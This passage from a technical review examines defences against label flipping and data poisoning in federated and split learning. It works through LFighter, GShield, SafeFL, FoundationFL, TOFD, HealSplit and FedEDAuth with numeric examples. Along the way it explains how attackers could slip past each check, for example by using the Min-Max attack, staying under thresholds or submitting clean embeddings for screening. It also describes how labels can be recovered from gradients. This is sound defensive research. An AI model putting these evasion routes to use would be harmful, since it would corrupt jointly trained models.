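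| Part of the update | Angle between the honest and poisoned versions |
|---|---|
| All weights | 0.41° |
| Last layer | 69° |
| Last layer, cat and dog weights only | 115° |
| Last layer, all other classes | 18° |

A server that compared whole updates would find almost no difference between a poisoned update and an honest one. Krum has this weakness in large neural networks because its distances include differences in millions of weights that have little to do with the attack.

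Jebreel and colleagues built a defence, now known as LFighter, on this finding. The server doesn't know which classes the attackers have chosen, so it has to identify them in each round.

1. It takes the last-layer gradients from every client's update and adds up their sizes for each class across all clients.
2. It picks the two classes with the largest totals as the likely source and target.
3. It sorts the clients into two groups by their gradients for these two classes, using k-means, a standard clustering method.
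4. It gives each group a score and discards the group with the lower one.
5. It averages the updates of the remaining clients as usual.

To calculate the score, the server finds the largest angle between each client's gradient and any other in the group, averages these angles, and multiplies the result by the group's share of the clients. If one group of 70 clients has an average of 80° and the other group of 30 has an average of 40°, the scores are 56 and 12, and the server discards the group of 30. The score favours large, varied groups because attackers who flip the same labels tend to send similar gradients, while honest clients differ more from one another. The server can therefore identify the attackers even when they make up half of the clients.

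The procedure discards one of the two groups in every round, so when no one is attacking, it discards the smaller or more uniform group of honest clients. This does little harm if the clients hold similar data, but it could exclude a few hospitals that treat the same rare condition.

Jebreel and colleagues designed a second version for the case where each client holds only one class. The server chooses the number of groups from the data. If two groups have their largest gradients for the same class, it discards the smaller one, assuming that there are fewer attackers than honest clients who hold the target class. It also discards any client that fits no group, which catches a lone attacker but would also exclude the only honest client with a certain class. The server has to determine which version to use, either by asking clients what classes they hold or by inspecting the signs of their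 gradients.

The experiments date from 2022 and used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, with up to half of the clients malicious. On MNIST with evenly mixed data, nearly every defence worked with up to 40% attackers, and even plain averaging did well, so that test barely distinguished the methods. The differences were clearer on CIFAR-10 with unevenly divided data. Jebreel and colleagues tracked how much the accuracy on the source class varied during training, as a fraction of its mean. Without attackers, this was 0.14 for both LFighter and plain averaging. With 40% attackers, it was 0.15 for LFighter, 0.28 for averaging and the median, and 0.45 for multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest.

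These attackers flipped labels and then trained as instructed. None of them edited the last-layer weights before sending the update, although a client that knows the defence could do so.

### A profile of normal updates

LFighter judges each round afresh. GShield, which Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, introduced, first learns what honest updates look like. In an opening phase of 5, 10 or 15 rounds, the server measures how closely the clients' last-layer gradients point in the same direction. It sorts the clients into two groups, keeps the larger and denser one, and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarity scores in that group. From then on, it accepts client $i$ only if its own score $s_i$ is close enough to the recorded mean:

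$$\frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

With a mean of 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a limit $z$ of 2, the server would accept a client with a score of 0.72 and reject one with 0.68. It would also reject a client with 0.95, whose update agrees unusually closely with the others, because the limit applies both above and below the mean.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested GShield on two network traffic datasets and two image datasets, with the data divided unevenly among 50 clients. They compared it with three of the older rules and with FLAME, which clusters updates and removes the outliers. The table gives the recall of the source class, in percent, after 5 opening rounds and with 25% of clients malicious.

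| Dataset | GShield | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 76.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 83.7 | 54.0 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 54.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3 | 80.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.9 | 86.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 |

GShield's lead on the first dataset is very large, but the results there are erratic. With 5 opening rounds, the median had a recall of 35% when 5% of clients were malicious and 80% when 10% were, although more attackers should do more harm. According to the paper's abstract, GShield improves accuracy on the targeted class by "43% to 65%". Those figures match the percentage-point gaps between GShield and the other methods in only one setting, the first dataset with 5% malicious clients.

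A bigger concern is that Sameera K. M. and colleagues let no malicious client act until GShield's opening phase was over, although they present it as needing neither clean data nor prior knowledge of the attackers. An attacker who takes part from the first round could help define what counts as normal. A server operator could use GShield safely if the first clients are known partners and strangers join later, but an app open to the public has no initial period with only trusted clients.

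### Testing how the models behave

A server can run each client's model on the same examples and compare the results instead of comparing weights. Suitable examples are hard to find, as FLTrust showed. SafeFL, a defence by Dou and colleagues, makes artificial ones from the global models that the server already has.

During the first 25 to 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models, averages only the largest cluster, and saves the resulting global model each time. It then looks for a small set of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ that would reproduce this history. It picks a saved model $w^{\alpha}$, trains it on the artificial examples for $\Delta$ steps to get $\hat w$, and adjusts the examples to bring $\hat w$ closer to the model that federated training actually reached $\Delta$ rounds later:

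$$\min_{X,\,Y}\ \lVert \hat w - w^{\alpha+\Delta}\rVert^2$$

Dou and colleagues used 15 steps and repeated the adjustment thousands of times to make 100 examples. The examples only have to give honest and malicious models different losses, so they needn't look like anyone's data.

In every later round, the server calculates the loss of each client's model on these examples. One version of SafeFL keeps the clients whose loss is no higher than the median. The other version groups the losses into clusters and keeps the clients in the largest one. If five models had losses of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 4.0, the first version would reject the last two, while the second would probably reject only the model with a loss of 4.0.

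Dou and colleagues report that, with 30% of clients malicious, the clustering version classified 94% to 100% of clients correctly in every combination of five datasets and six attacks. Under one of these attacks, an adaptive one, FLTrust classified 70% to 79% correctly. When all clients were honest, the clustering version classified 98% to 100% correctly.

The accuracy figures for the median version don't fit its rule. If it rejects half of the clients in every round, it should be right about 50% of the time when nobody attacks, and at most 80% of the time when 30% of clients are malicious. Dou and colleagues report 92% to 99% in the first case and 87% to 100% in the second. Their columns for false alarms and missed attackers also match the stated share of malicious clients only if the two columns are swapped. These discrepancies make the detection results hard to rely on until someone reproduces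 them. The main comparison covers crafted updates and backdoors but not label flipping, so it doesn't show how well SafeFL detects a client that trains normally on false labels. Such a client's model would still do well on most classes, and its loss might rise only a little.

AntiFLipper, a defence against label flipping, has the clients evaluate the global model on their own data. They are better placed than the server to do this, since a client with correctly labelled cat images can notice when the model starts classifying them as dogs. But malicious clients also evaluate the model and can report false results. A client whose labels are flipped would also find that a poisoned model agrees with its data.

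Another defence, model consistency, deals with attackers who train on artificial data instead of relabelling their own. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that learns to imitate real examples, and can make the imitations noisy enough to harm the model without looking out of place. A GAN's output is more regular than real data, so models trained on it are unusually consistent, and the defence relies on this consistency. It helps little against ordinary label flipping, where the attacker's inputs are as varied as other participants'.

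### Honest clients who look unusual

All these defences depend on a contrast between honest and malicious updates, and non-IID data weaken that contrast. In the five-client example, A, B and C lie within 0.41 of one another, so if they were the only honest clients, an attacker would have to stay very close to them to blend in. With D included, the largest distance between honest updates is 1.89. The attacker could then send (1.0, −0.5), which pushes the second weight in the wrong direction, and still be within 1.7 of every honest client.

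The Min-Max attack exploits the variation among honest updates. It keeps the distance from each malicious update to any honest one below the largest distance between two honest updates. Fang and colleagues tested it on a set of shopping records in 100 classes, with 20% of the clients malicious. The error rose from 21% to 40% when the server combined updates with the trimmed mean, and from 23% to 49% with the median.

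The defence FoundationFL makes the updates less varied before applying one of the older rules. The server forms two vectors, one from the largest value that any client sent for each weight and one from the smallest. It measures the distance from each client's update to the nearer vector and selects the update with the greatest distance. It then adds copies of this update, by default half as many as there are clients, and takes the median or trimmed mean of the originals and copies together.

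Fang and colleagues tested it against label flipping in which malicious clients reverse the order of the classes. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a 0 becomes a 9 and a 1 becomes an 8. The table gives the error without and with the attack, again with 20% of clients malicious. In the last column, each client holds only four of the ten digits.

| Rule | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, four digits per client |
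|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 18% → 21% | 22% → 30% | 6% → 27% |
| Trimmed mean | 21% → 29% | 25% → 32% | 8% → 31% |
| Median | 23% → 27% | 25% → 30% | 7% → 32% |
| FoundationFL with trimmed mean | 18% → 18% | 22% → 23% | 6% → 8% |
| FoundationFL with median | 18% → 20% | 23% → 25% | 6% → 10% |

The two older rules, the median and the trimmed mean, did no better than plain averaging under attack in any of the three settings, and both had higher error when there was no attack. A server operator who adopts either to stop label flipping may therefore make the model worse. When each client had examples of only four digits, the attack lowered the median's accuracy by 25 percentage points. FoundationFL's accuracy fell by at most 4 points in these tests. GAS, which judges updates in pieces, did slightly better than FoundationFL in the last setting, with errors of 6% and 7% under attack,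 but it was much weaker against the Trim attack.

It's less clear why FoundationFL works. In the five-client example, the two extreme vectors are (2.0, 1.2) and (−5.0, −4.0), and the server selects D's update because its distance to the nearer of the two is the largest. Adding two copies of D's update moves the median from (1.0, 0.9) to (1.2, −0.4), which reverses the sign of the second weight. Two weights are too few to predict what happens with thousands, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the selected update is typical, or even that it comes from an honest client. When Fang and colleagues updated the model with the selected update alone, the error reached 91% under two of the attacks, so the server had probably been selecting malicious updates. The defence therefore relies on the median or trimmed mean applied afterwards to limit the damage.

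Fang and colleagues prove that training ends up close to the best model, but the proof assumes that the server makes the added updates from a clean dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data. The actual method has no such dataset and copies a client's update instead. The proof also assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks don't have.

The experimental support is broader, with six datasets and twelve attacks. Even with 45% of clients malicious, the error on MNIST stayed at or below 12%. At 50%, one attack raised it to 64% with the trimmed mean and 27% with the median. Two of the attacks are labelled "adaptive", but they come from a 2019 paper, so they weren't designed to target FoundationFL. As with GShield and SafeFL, the published comparison comes from the defence's own designers, so it can't rank the defences as an independent benchmark could.

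### Judging clients by their effect on the server's layers

In split learning, the server can also monitor its own weights. When clients train one after another, each changes the server's layers through the examples it sends. SafeSplit, a defence against backdoors, compares these changes from one client to the next, measuring both how much the server's weights have changed and how far their direction has turned. If a client's changes stand out, the server restores an earlier copy of its layers that appears clean and continues training from there.

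SafeSplit needs nothing from the clients beyond ordinary training, and they don't have to share their labels, because it uses only the server's own weights. But it has the same difficulty with non-IID data, because an honest client that brings the first examples of a rare disease should change the server's layers more than the clients before it did. It also doesn't compare embeddings with labels, even when the server receives both. If a client sends a few cat embeddings labelled "dog" among hundreds of correctly labelled ones, its overall effect on the server's layers may look ordinary, although the server could examine each false pair.

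## How to test submitted embeddings against their labels

In split federated learning where clients send their labels, the main server receives each embedding with the label the client claims for it. The server can therefore run a consistency check to test whether the embedding is plausible for that label. If it does this before calculating the loss, it can keep a false pair from affecting its layers. Defences that use only model updates act later, after the client has trained on its false labels.

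### The general procedure

A server that runs a consistency check repeats five steps in every round.

1. It groups the embeddings by claimed label.
2. It compares each group with a reference distribution for that class, which is its estimate of what honest embeddings of the class look like. In the simplest case this is a mean and a spread.
3. It scores the clients, the individual embeddings (samples), or both, by how far they lie from the reference.
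4. It discards, replaces or down-weights whatever scores badly, and trains on the rest.
5. It updates the reference with the embeddings it has accepted.

Scoring clients and scoring samples detect different attacks. Suppose the honest embeddings of a class have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and a client shifts all 100 of its embeddings by 0.5. No single embedding looks odd, but the client's average does, because the average of 100 honest embeddings normally lies within about 0.1 or 0.2 of the class mean in any direction. If a client instead sends 98 true embeddings and 2 false ones that lie 4 units from the class mean, its average moves by only 0.08, but a test of single samples can find both false ones.

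When the server discards a sample, it calculates no gradient for it and returns none to the client, so the sample changes neither the server's layers nor the client's. Down-weighting is a milder option. Multiplying a suspicious sample's loss by 0.3 would reduce its effect on the weights to 30%, so less useful training signal would be lost if the sample turned out to be honest.

Three recent defences carry out the procedure in different ways. *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026) compares clients with a reference for every class, then filters the samples of suspicious-looking clients. *HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) links each embedding to its nearest neighbours and replaces poorly connected ones. *FedEDAuth* (Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary federated learning, where a separate server checks each client's embeddings before the client may train.

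| Defence | What the server compares embeddings with | What it scores | What it does with a bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFD | The mean and spread of each class, updated every round | Clients, then samples of suspicious clients | Discards the sample |
| HealSplit | The other embeddings from the same round | Samples | Replaces the sample with an artificial one |
| FedEDAuth | The mean and spread of each class in a trusted dataset | Clients | Excludes the client from training |

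### An example with two classes

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Embeddings from honest clients centre on (0, 0) for class A and (4, 0) for class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. A client submits the embedding (3.8, 0.2).

To score it, the server can use the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a class mean in units of that class's own spread. If the coordinates vary independently, the squared distance from class $k$ is

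$$D_k(h) = \sum_j \frac{(h_j - \mu_{k,j})^2}{\sigma_{k,j}^2}$$

where $\mu_{k,j}$ and $\sigma_{k,j}$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $j$ in that class. If the client claims label A, the distance is 3.8² + 0.2² = 14.48. If it claims label B, the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

The server then needs a threshold above which it flags a sample. If the honest embeddings follow a bell curve in each direction, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the share of honest samples with a squared distance above $D$ is $e^{-D/2}$. A quarter of the squared distances lie below 0.58, the first quartile ($Q_1$), and a quarter lie above 2.77, the third quartile ($Q_3$). The gap between the quartiles, 2.20, is the interquartile range (IQR). A common threshold is $Q_3$ plus a multiple of the IQR.

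| Threshold | Value | Honest A samples flagged | B samples labelled A that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_3$ + IQR | 4.97 | 1 in 12 | 2.6% |
| $Q_3$ + 2 IQR | 7.17 | 1 in 36 | 7.0% |

Both thresholds flag (3.8, 0.2) under label A and accept it under label B. The stricter threshold wrongly flags three times as many honest samples as the looser one, but lets through fewer than half as many false labels.

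The result depends heavily on how tightly the class's embeddings cluster. If class A had a standard deviation of 3 in the first direction, the same embedding would have a squared distance of only 1.64 from it, and a false label A would pass either test with the same thresholds. A consistency check is therefore weak for classes whose honest embeddings are still widely scattered at the cut layer.

The result also depends on whether the server checks only the distance from the claimed class or compares it with the distances from other classes. An honest but unusual embedding labelled A, at (−3, 2), has a squared distance of 13 from class A, so both thresholds flag it, although its squared distance from class B is 53. A server that only required the label to match the nearest class would accept it. But that server would also accept an altered vector such as (−30, 0), which is nearer to A than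 to B but resembles nothing an honest client would send. TOFD and FedEDAuth both measure the distance from the claimed class alone, so they can detect strange embeddings as well as false labels, but they also flag more honest clients with unusual data.

### Screening clients class by class

TOFD begins by checking clients, because testing every sample in every batch would be slow. The server first compresses each embedding to fewer numbers, then computes the mean and variance of each coordinate across the embeddings that client $i$ has sent under label $k$. In effect, it fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to each client's embeddings in each class, ignoring correlations between coordinates. With 50 coordinates, it estimates 50 variances instead of the 1,275 numbers in a full covariance matrix, which a client would seldom have enough samples of a class to estimate. However, ignoring correlations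 means the fit can miss an embedding that is ordinary on every coordinate but unusual in how the coordinates combine.

The server compares each client's Gaussian with its reference for the class from earlier rounds. The measure is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other. For Gaussians without correlations it has a simple form:

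$$W_{i,k}^2 = \lVert \mu_{i,k} - \mu_{G,k} \rVert^2 + \sum_j (\sigma_{i,k,j} - \sigma_{G,k,j})^2$$

Here $\mu_{i,k}$ and $\sigma_{i,k}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the client's embeddings, and $\mu_{G,k}$ and $\sigma_{G,k}$ are those of the reference. The second term matters when falsely labelled embeddings lie on both sides of the class and leave its mean unchanged. If a client's mean matches the reference but its standard deviation is 3 in both directions instead of 1, its distance is 2.83.

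The server then sorts out the clients whose distance is unusually large for that class. It takes the median of all clients' distances, $M_k$, and the median absolute deviation, $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, which is the median of how far each distance lies from $M_k$. A client belongs to the "safe zone" of the class if

$$\frac{W_{i,k} - M_k}{\mathrm{MAD}_k / 0.6745} \le 3$$

Dividing by 0.6745 converts the median absolute deviation into an estimate of the standard deviation, so the rule accepts clients up to three standard deviations above the median. It has no lower limit, since a client can't be too close to the reference.

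Suppose seven clients send embeddings labelled A. Each client's embeddings have the same spread as the reference, so only the means differ. Along the first axis, where the reference mean is 0, five clients have means of 0.3, −0.4, 0.5, −0.6 and 0.7. The sixth client is honest but has unusual data, with a mean of 1.8. The seventh is an attacker that relabels B as A, and has a mean of 4.0. The median distance is 0.6 and the median absolute deviation is 0.2, which puts the limit at 1.49. The sixth and seventh clients exceed it. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, all seven would have passed, because the attacker's distance inflates both and raises the limit to 4.9.

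The median protects the server only while most clients that submit embeddings for a class are honest. Suppose five clients submit embeddings for class A, two honest ones with distances of 0.4 and 0.6 and three malicious ones with distances of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.2. The median is now 3.9 and the limit rises to about 5.2, so the server accepts all five. Malicious clients can form a majority in a rare class even if they are a small minority overall.

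### Readmitting unusual honest clients

The first test treated the honest client at 1.8 as a suspect. TOFD has a second test for such cases, which measures how far a suspect would shift the combined embeddings of the safe zone. Let $C_k$ be the clients in the safe zone, and let $\Delta(S_1, S_2, k)$ be the Wasserstein distance between the pooled class-$k$ embeddings of two sets of clients. Each suspect gets a distributional consistency score:

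$$\mathrm{DCS}_{i,k} = \Delta(C_k,\ C_k \cup \{i\},\ k)$$

The server compares this with the largest shift it can cause by removing one accepted client, a quantity that Xie and colleagues call the margin perturbation:

$$\mathrm{MP}_k = \max_{i \in C_k} \Delta(C_k,\ C_k \setminus \{i\},\ k)$$

If adding the suspect moves the pool no further than this, the server readmits the suspect. Otherwise, the server treats the client as malicious and infers that it is attacking class $k$. When a client relabels B as A, the false pairs appear among the A embeddings, so TOFD identifies A, the attacker's target class.

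In the example, suppose each of the five accepted clients sent 20 embeddings labelled A. Removing the client at −0.6 shifts the pool by 0.18, more than removing any other client does, so the margin is 0.18. The table shows the results for the two suspects if they send different numbers of embeddings.

| Suspect | Embeddings labelled A | Shift in the pool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, mean 1.8 | 20 | 0.32 | Still suspicious |
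| Honest, mean 1.8 | 5 | 0.10 | Readmitted |
| Malicious, mean 4.0 | 20 | 0.96 | Still suspicious |
| Malicious, mean 4.0 | 2 | 0.14 | Readmitted |

The score thus depends on both how many embeddings a client sends and how unusual they are. This helps honest clients with only a few examples of a class. Their means and spreads are poor estimates, so they can easily fail the first test by chance, and the second test lets them back in. It helps much less when an honest client has plenty of unusual data, such as a hospital with a distinctive group of patients, because that client would shift the pool as noticeably as an attacker would.

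The second test also readmits the malicious client that sent only two false labels. TOFD accepts every class-$k$ embedding from a client in the safe zone without testing it, so both false pairs would go into training. A client that hid two false labels among 18 true ones would probably never become a suspect, since its distance from the reference would be about 0.7. These conclusions follow from the formulas rather than from a published experiment. They suggest that TOFD works better against clients that falsify much of a class than against many clients that each falsify a little.

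### Filtering samples and countering what remains

A malicious client may have relabelled only some of its data, and the rest can still be useful. TOFD therefore tests the samples of each rejected client individually, but only in the classes where the client failed. It calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance of each sample from the reference and discards the sample if the distance exceeds

$$\tau_k = Q_{3,k} + \left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{MP}_k - \mathrm{MP}_{\min}}{\mathrm{MP}_{\max} - \mathrm{MP}_{\min}}\right)\mathrm{IQR}_k$$

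The quartiles come from the samples of accepted clients, and $\mathrm{MP}_{\min}$ and $\mathrm{MP}_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest margins among all classes. The class whose accepted clients agree most closely gets a multiplier of 1, and the class whose accepted clients differ most gets 2. In the earlier example, these multipliers give thresholds of 4.97 and 7.17, which wrongly flag 1 in 12 and 1 in 36 honest samples. Only samples from rejected clients would be flagged, so training would lose less honest data than those rates suggest.

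The multiplier depends on how the classes rank against one another, so it can exaggerate small differences between their margins. In a task with two classes, one class gets a multiplier of 1 and the other gets 2, even if their margins are 0.18 and 0.19. If the margins were equal, the formula would divide zero by zero, and the server would need a separate rule.

Xie and colleagues tested a version of TOFD without the sample filter, in which the server discarded everything a rejected client had sent for the class. Removing the filter lowered accuracy more than removing any other single part they tested, especially on non-IID data. This supports filtering samples rather than rejecting clients outright.

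After filtering, the server moves its reference towards the accepted embeddings:

$$P_{G,k}^{(t)} = (1-\beta)\,P_{G,k}^{(t-1)} + \beta\,\hat P_k^{(t)}$$

With their setting of β = 0.2, a reference mean of 0 moves to 0.1 when the accepted embeddings have a mean of 0.5. The reference has to move because the same image produces a different embedding as the clients' layers change during training. A patient attacker could use these updates to make the reference drift.

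Some damage can get past both tests, because some false pairs will fall below the threshold and the fed server still averages in the malicious clients' layers. TOFD tries to counteract this damage with a second network, the guidance model, which has the same design as the server's layers. The server trains it on the discarded samples so that it learns the attacker's rule. It then trains its own layers to disagree with the guidance model on those samples:

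$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|Z^-|}\sum_{z \in Z^-} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(z;R)\,\|\,f(z;h)\big)$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the accepted samples, $Z^-$ is the set of discarded samples, and $f(z;R)$ and $f(z;h)$ are the class probabilities from the guidance model and the server's layers, respectively. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. Xie and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.2.

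Suppose the embedding (3.8, 0.2) is again falsely labelled A, and the guidance model has learned to give A a probability of 0.9. If the server's layers give A a probability of 0.8, the divergence is 0.04 and the extra term lowers the loss by less than 0.01. If they give A a probability of 0.2, the divergence is 1.15 and the term lowers the loss by 0.23. Training therefore favours the lower probability, which is correct because the label is false.

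The reasoning holds only if the discarded samples are false. If the filter has discarded an honest sample, the guidance model may learn the correct answer from it, and the extra term will then push the server's layers away from that answer. The divergence also has no upper limit, so the server could keep lowering its loss by increasing it. A small λ slows this but doesn't set a limit. In Xie and colleagues' tests, removing the term reduced accuracy only slightly, so a defender worried about these effects would lose little accuracy by leaving it out.

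Xie and colleagues also prove that training with TOFD settles close to a point where the gradient is zero. How close depends on a bias term that grows with the threshold, the spread of the classes and the share of false samples that the filter misses. The theorem takes that share as given, so it does not guarantee that the filter will catch a particular attack. It also assumes that the error from discarding honest samples vanishes over time.

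### Linking embeddings to their neighbours

HealSplit needs no stored reference for each class. It starts from an observation about poisoned embeddings: they tend to resemble one another and to lie apart from the honest ones. The server therefore builds a graph in which every embedding from the round is a point, and links two points if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. The strength of the link between embeddings $z_k$ and $z_j$ is

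$$W_{kj} = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert z_k - z_j \rVert^2\right)$$

and it is zero if they aren't mutual neighbours. The constant γ depends on the typical distance between points, which keeps the strengths comparable when all the embeddings grow or shrink.

The server then scores each point with a variant of PageRank, the method that Google first used to rank web pages by their links. Each point repeatedly passes its score on to its neighbours in equal parts, and receives a fixed amount of its own:

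$$r_k \leftarrow \alpha \sum_{w \in N(k)} \frac{r_w}{d_w} + (1-\alpha)\,v_k$$

$N(k)$ is the set of points linked to $k$, $d_w$ is the number of links at point $w$, $v_k$ is the fixed amount, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score comes from neighbours. A low score marks a point as anomalous.

With α = 0.85 and a fixed amount of 1 for every point, a point with no links scores 0.15 and a point in a large, evenly linked group scores 1, so HealSplit handles lone outliers well. However, three poisoned points linked only to one another also score 1, because each receives from the other two as much as it gives away. In any group without outside links, the average score equals the average of the group's fixed amounts. A tight, isolated cluster of poisoned embeddings, which is the pattern HealSplit is meant to find, will therefore score low only if $v_k$ is already lower there than elsewhere.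 Xie and Lyu call $v_k$ "personalized", but their formulas don't specify how to set it, so anyone who reimplements the defence would have to decide this first.

To set the cut-off, the server fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and looks for the dip that separates the low scores from the rest. It also caps the cut-off at a chosen percentile. With a cap at the 20th percentile, the server flags at most about a fifth of the samples, so it will miss some poisoned samples if more than that are poisoned.

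Neither the link formula nor the score formula uses the labels. If a client sends the ordinary class B embedding (3.8, 0.2) with the label A, the embedding keeps all its links to the other B embeddings, so the graph and the score are the same as if the label were true. A pure label flip should therefore escape HealSplit's detector when the client first sends it. This is an inference from the printed formulas and assumes that labels play no part in setting $v_k$.

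The published accuracy figures are inconclusive. Under label flipping on MNIST, Xie and Lyu report 96.7% for HealSplit, while Xie and colleagues report 67.2% for it in their TOFD experiments, which used ten times as many clients. A defender could use the graph against label flipping by building a separate one for each claimed class. In a graph of only A embeddings, (3.8, 0.2) would have few or no mutual neighbours except other embeddings falsely labelled A.

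### Replacing suspicious embeddings

When HealSplit flags an embedding, it replaces it with an artificial one where possible, so that training doesn't lose the example. It generates the replacements with a GAN trained to imitate the embeddings from the current round that it classifies as clean. One round supplies little data, so the artificial embeddings may be poor or may not match their intended labels. The server therefore uses only those to which another network, the "consistency validation student", assigns the intended label with high confidence.

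The student learns from two other networks, called teachers, by distillation. It trains on examples and also adjusts its output probabilities to resemble the teachers'.

- The "vanilla" teacher trains on the embeddings that passed the graph test, and provides a model of clean data.
- The "anomaly-influence debiasing" teacher learns three tasks at once: to tell poisoned embeddings from clean ones, to recognise which client sent an embedding, and to classify it.

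The second teacher's tasks can interfere with each other. For example, if all the poisoned embeddings come from one client, the teacher could learn to treat that client's embeddings as suspect instead of learning to recognise the poison. To control this interference, the server measures how well the gradients of two tasks agree, combines that measure with the scores from the graph, and uses the result to weight the tasks of recognising the client and the class.

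The server also adjusts how much the student learns from each teacher. The weight of the vanilla teacher, μ, changes at each step according to

$$\mu_t = m\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\sigma\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{L_V - L_A}{L_V + L_A + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $L_V$ and $L_A$ measure how far the student is from the vanilla and the debiasing teacher, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, κ sets how strongly the weights react and ε prevents division by zero. The other teacher's weight follows the same rule with $L_V$ and $L_A$ exchanged. Suppose both weights are 0.5, $m$ is 0.9, κ is 1, $L_V$ is 0.6 and $L_A$ is 0.2. The vanilla teacher's weight rises to 0.51 and the other's falls to 0.49. The student thus pays slightly more attention to the teacher that it currently matches less well, and the momentum $m$ prevents sudden swings.

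The formulas don't make clear how the student learns to check labels. Its printed loss has terms for telling poisoned from clean embeddings and for recognising the client, but none for classification. The vanilla teacher's printed loss covers only poison detection, so knowledge of the classes would have to come from the debiasing teacher alone. This may be a notation error, but the student is the only part of HealSplit that compares an embedding with a label, and it does so only for artificial embeddings.

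Xie and Lyu also offer a proof that the substitutes bring the clients' gradients on the server's layers closer together. The proof requires a client's share of clean samples to equal the share among all clients combined. An honest client, whose samples are all clean, can't meet that condition if any other client has poisoned samples.

HealSplit also requires a lot of computation, because the server has to train a GAN, two teachers and a student in addition to the intended model. Xie and colleagues, who include both of HealSplit's designers, give this as a reason for developing TOFD. TOFD compares embeddings with their claimed class, which is a simpler and more direct test for label flipping.

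### Checking clients before they train

A consistency check can also work in federated averaging if clients are willing to send embeddings for it. FedEDAuth applies this approach in the electronics industry, where chip makers, distributors and test laboratories want to train a model that recognises counterfeit chips in photographs without sharing the photographs. Some participants may be dishonest.

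FedEDAuth adds an authentication server, independent of the one that combines the updates. The authentication server holds a trusted set of chip images and gives every client the same fixed encoder, a vision transformer (a type of image network). Each client runs the encoder on its own images and returns the embeddings with their labels. Only clients that pass the check go on to train a separate network in the usual way. Because the encoder never changes, the authentication server doesn't have to update its reference, whereas TOFD does.

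From the trusted images the authentication server calculates the mean and full covariance of each class, and a Mahalanobis threshold that covers, for example, 99% of the trusted embeddings. In the two-class example that threshold would be a squared distance of 9.21, so (3.8, 0.2) with the label A would count as an outlier at 14.48. The server then calculates three measures for every client:

- The outlier fraction, $F_i$, is the share of the client's embeddings beyond the threshold for their claimed class.
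- The mean shift, $M_i$, is the distance between the client's class mean and the trusted one, averaged over the classes.
- The micro-cluster score, $C_i$, shows whether the client's embeddings include a compact group far from the trusted ones. To find it, the server pools both sets of embeddings for a class and divides them into two clusters.

It combines them into one suspicion score:

$$S_i = w_F F_i^{\,p} + w_M M_i + w_C C_i$$

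The operator chooses the weights and the exponent $p$. With $p = 2$, an outlier fraction of 0.02 becomes 0.0004 and one of 0.95 becomes about 0.90, so a few outliers barely penalise an honest client.

The three measures would respond differently to flipped labels. If a client in the two-class example relabelled a fifth of its B images as A, those embeddings would form a compact group around (4, 0) among its A embeddings, which the micro-cluster score is meant to detect. The mean shift is less suitable when there are many classes, because it averages over all of them. An attack that moves one class mean by 4 units gives an average shift of 2 with two classes, but only 0.04 with a hundred.

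Lodge and colleagues, however, tested a different attack. They used 6,387 chip images and altered 3,000 of them to look counterfeit by adding scratches, smudges and faded surfaces. Five of the 50 clients were malicious and held 4.46% of the data. They added faint scratches to all their images, both authentic and counterfeit, and kept the original labels. FedEDAuth gave these five clients the highest suspicion scores in every trial and flagged no honest client. When the malicious clients altered only half of their images, one of them became indistinguishable from the honest clients.

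The attack was mild, lowering the accuracy of plain averaging from 94.47% to 93.01%. Excluding the five clients restored it to 94.17%. Lodge and colleagues gave the outlier fraction the largest weight because it had worked best against this attack, so another attack might need other weights. They leave label flipping, and attackers who know about the check, to future work. To catch flipped labels, the check would need the fixed encoder to place authentic and counterfeit chips in different regions, which is uncertain when they differ only by small marks on the surface.

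A malicious client could also pass FedEDAuth's check by submitting embeddings of clean, correctly labelled images, and then train locally on poisoned ones. Nothing in the design makes the client train on the images used for the check. The experiment didn't test this attack. Split federated learning avoids the problem because the main server trains on the same embeddings it checks. A defender who uses FedEDAuth should therefore keep inspecting approved clients' model updates.

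## When the server holds the labels and clients supply only features

In vertical federated learning, the active party keeps the labels, so a malicious passive party can't change them. Several papers call this arrangement vertical split learning, or just split learning, when the parties divide one neural network between them. A malicious passive party can still change the gradients it trains on, or add a trigger to the embeddings it sends, to make the model misclassify chosen inputs. Both methods work best when the attacker knows which examples belong to which class, so attackers have looked for ways to infer the labels.

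### Recovering labels from gradients

*Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) studies a system in which each party's layers output one score per class. The active party adds up the parties' scores, converts the totals into probabilities and calculates the loss. For a single example, the gradient for each score is the model's probability for that class, minus 1 if the class is the true one. Only the true class has a negative entry, so a passive party that receives this gradient can identify the label.

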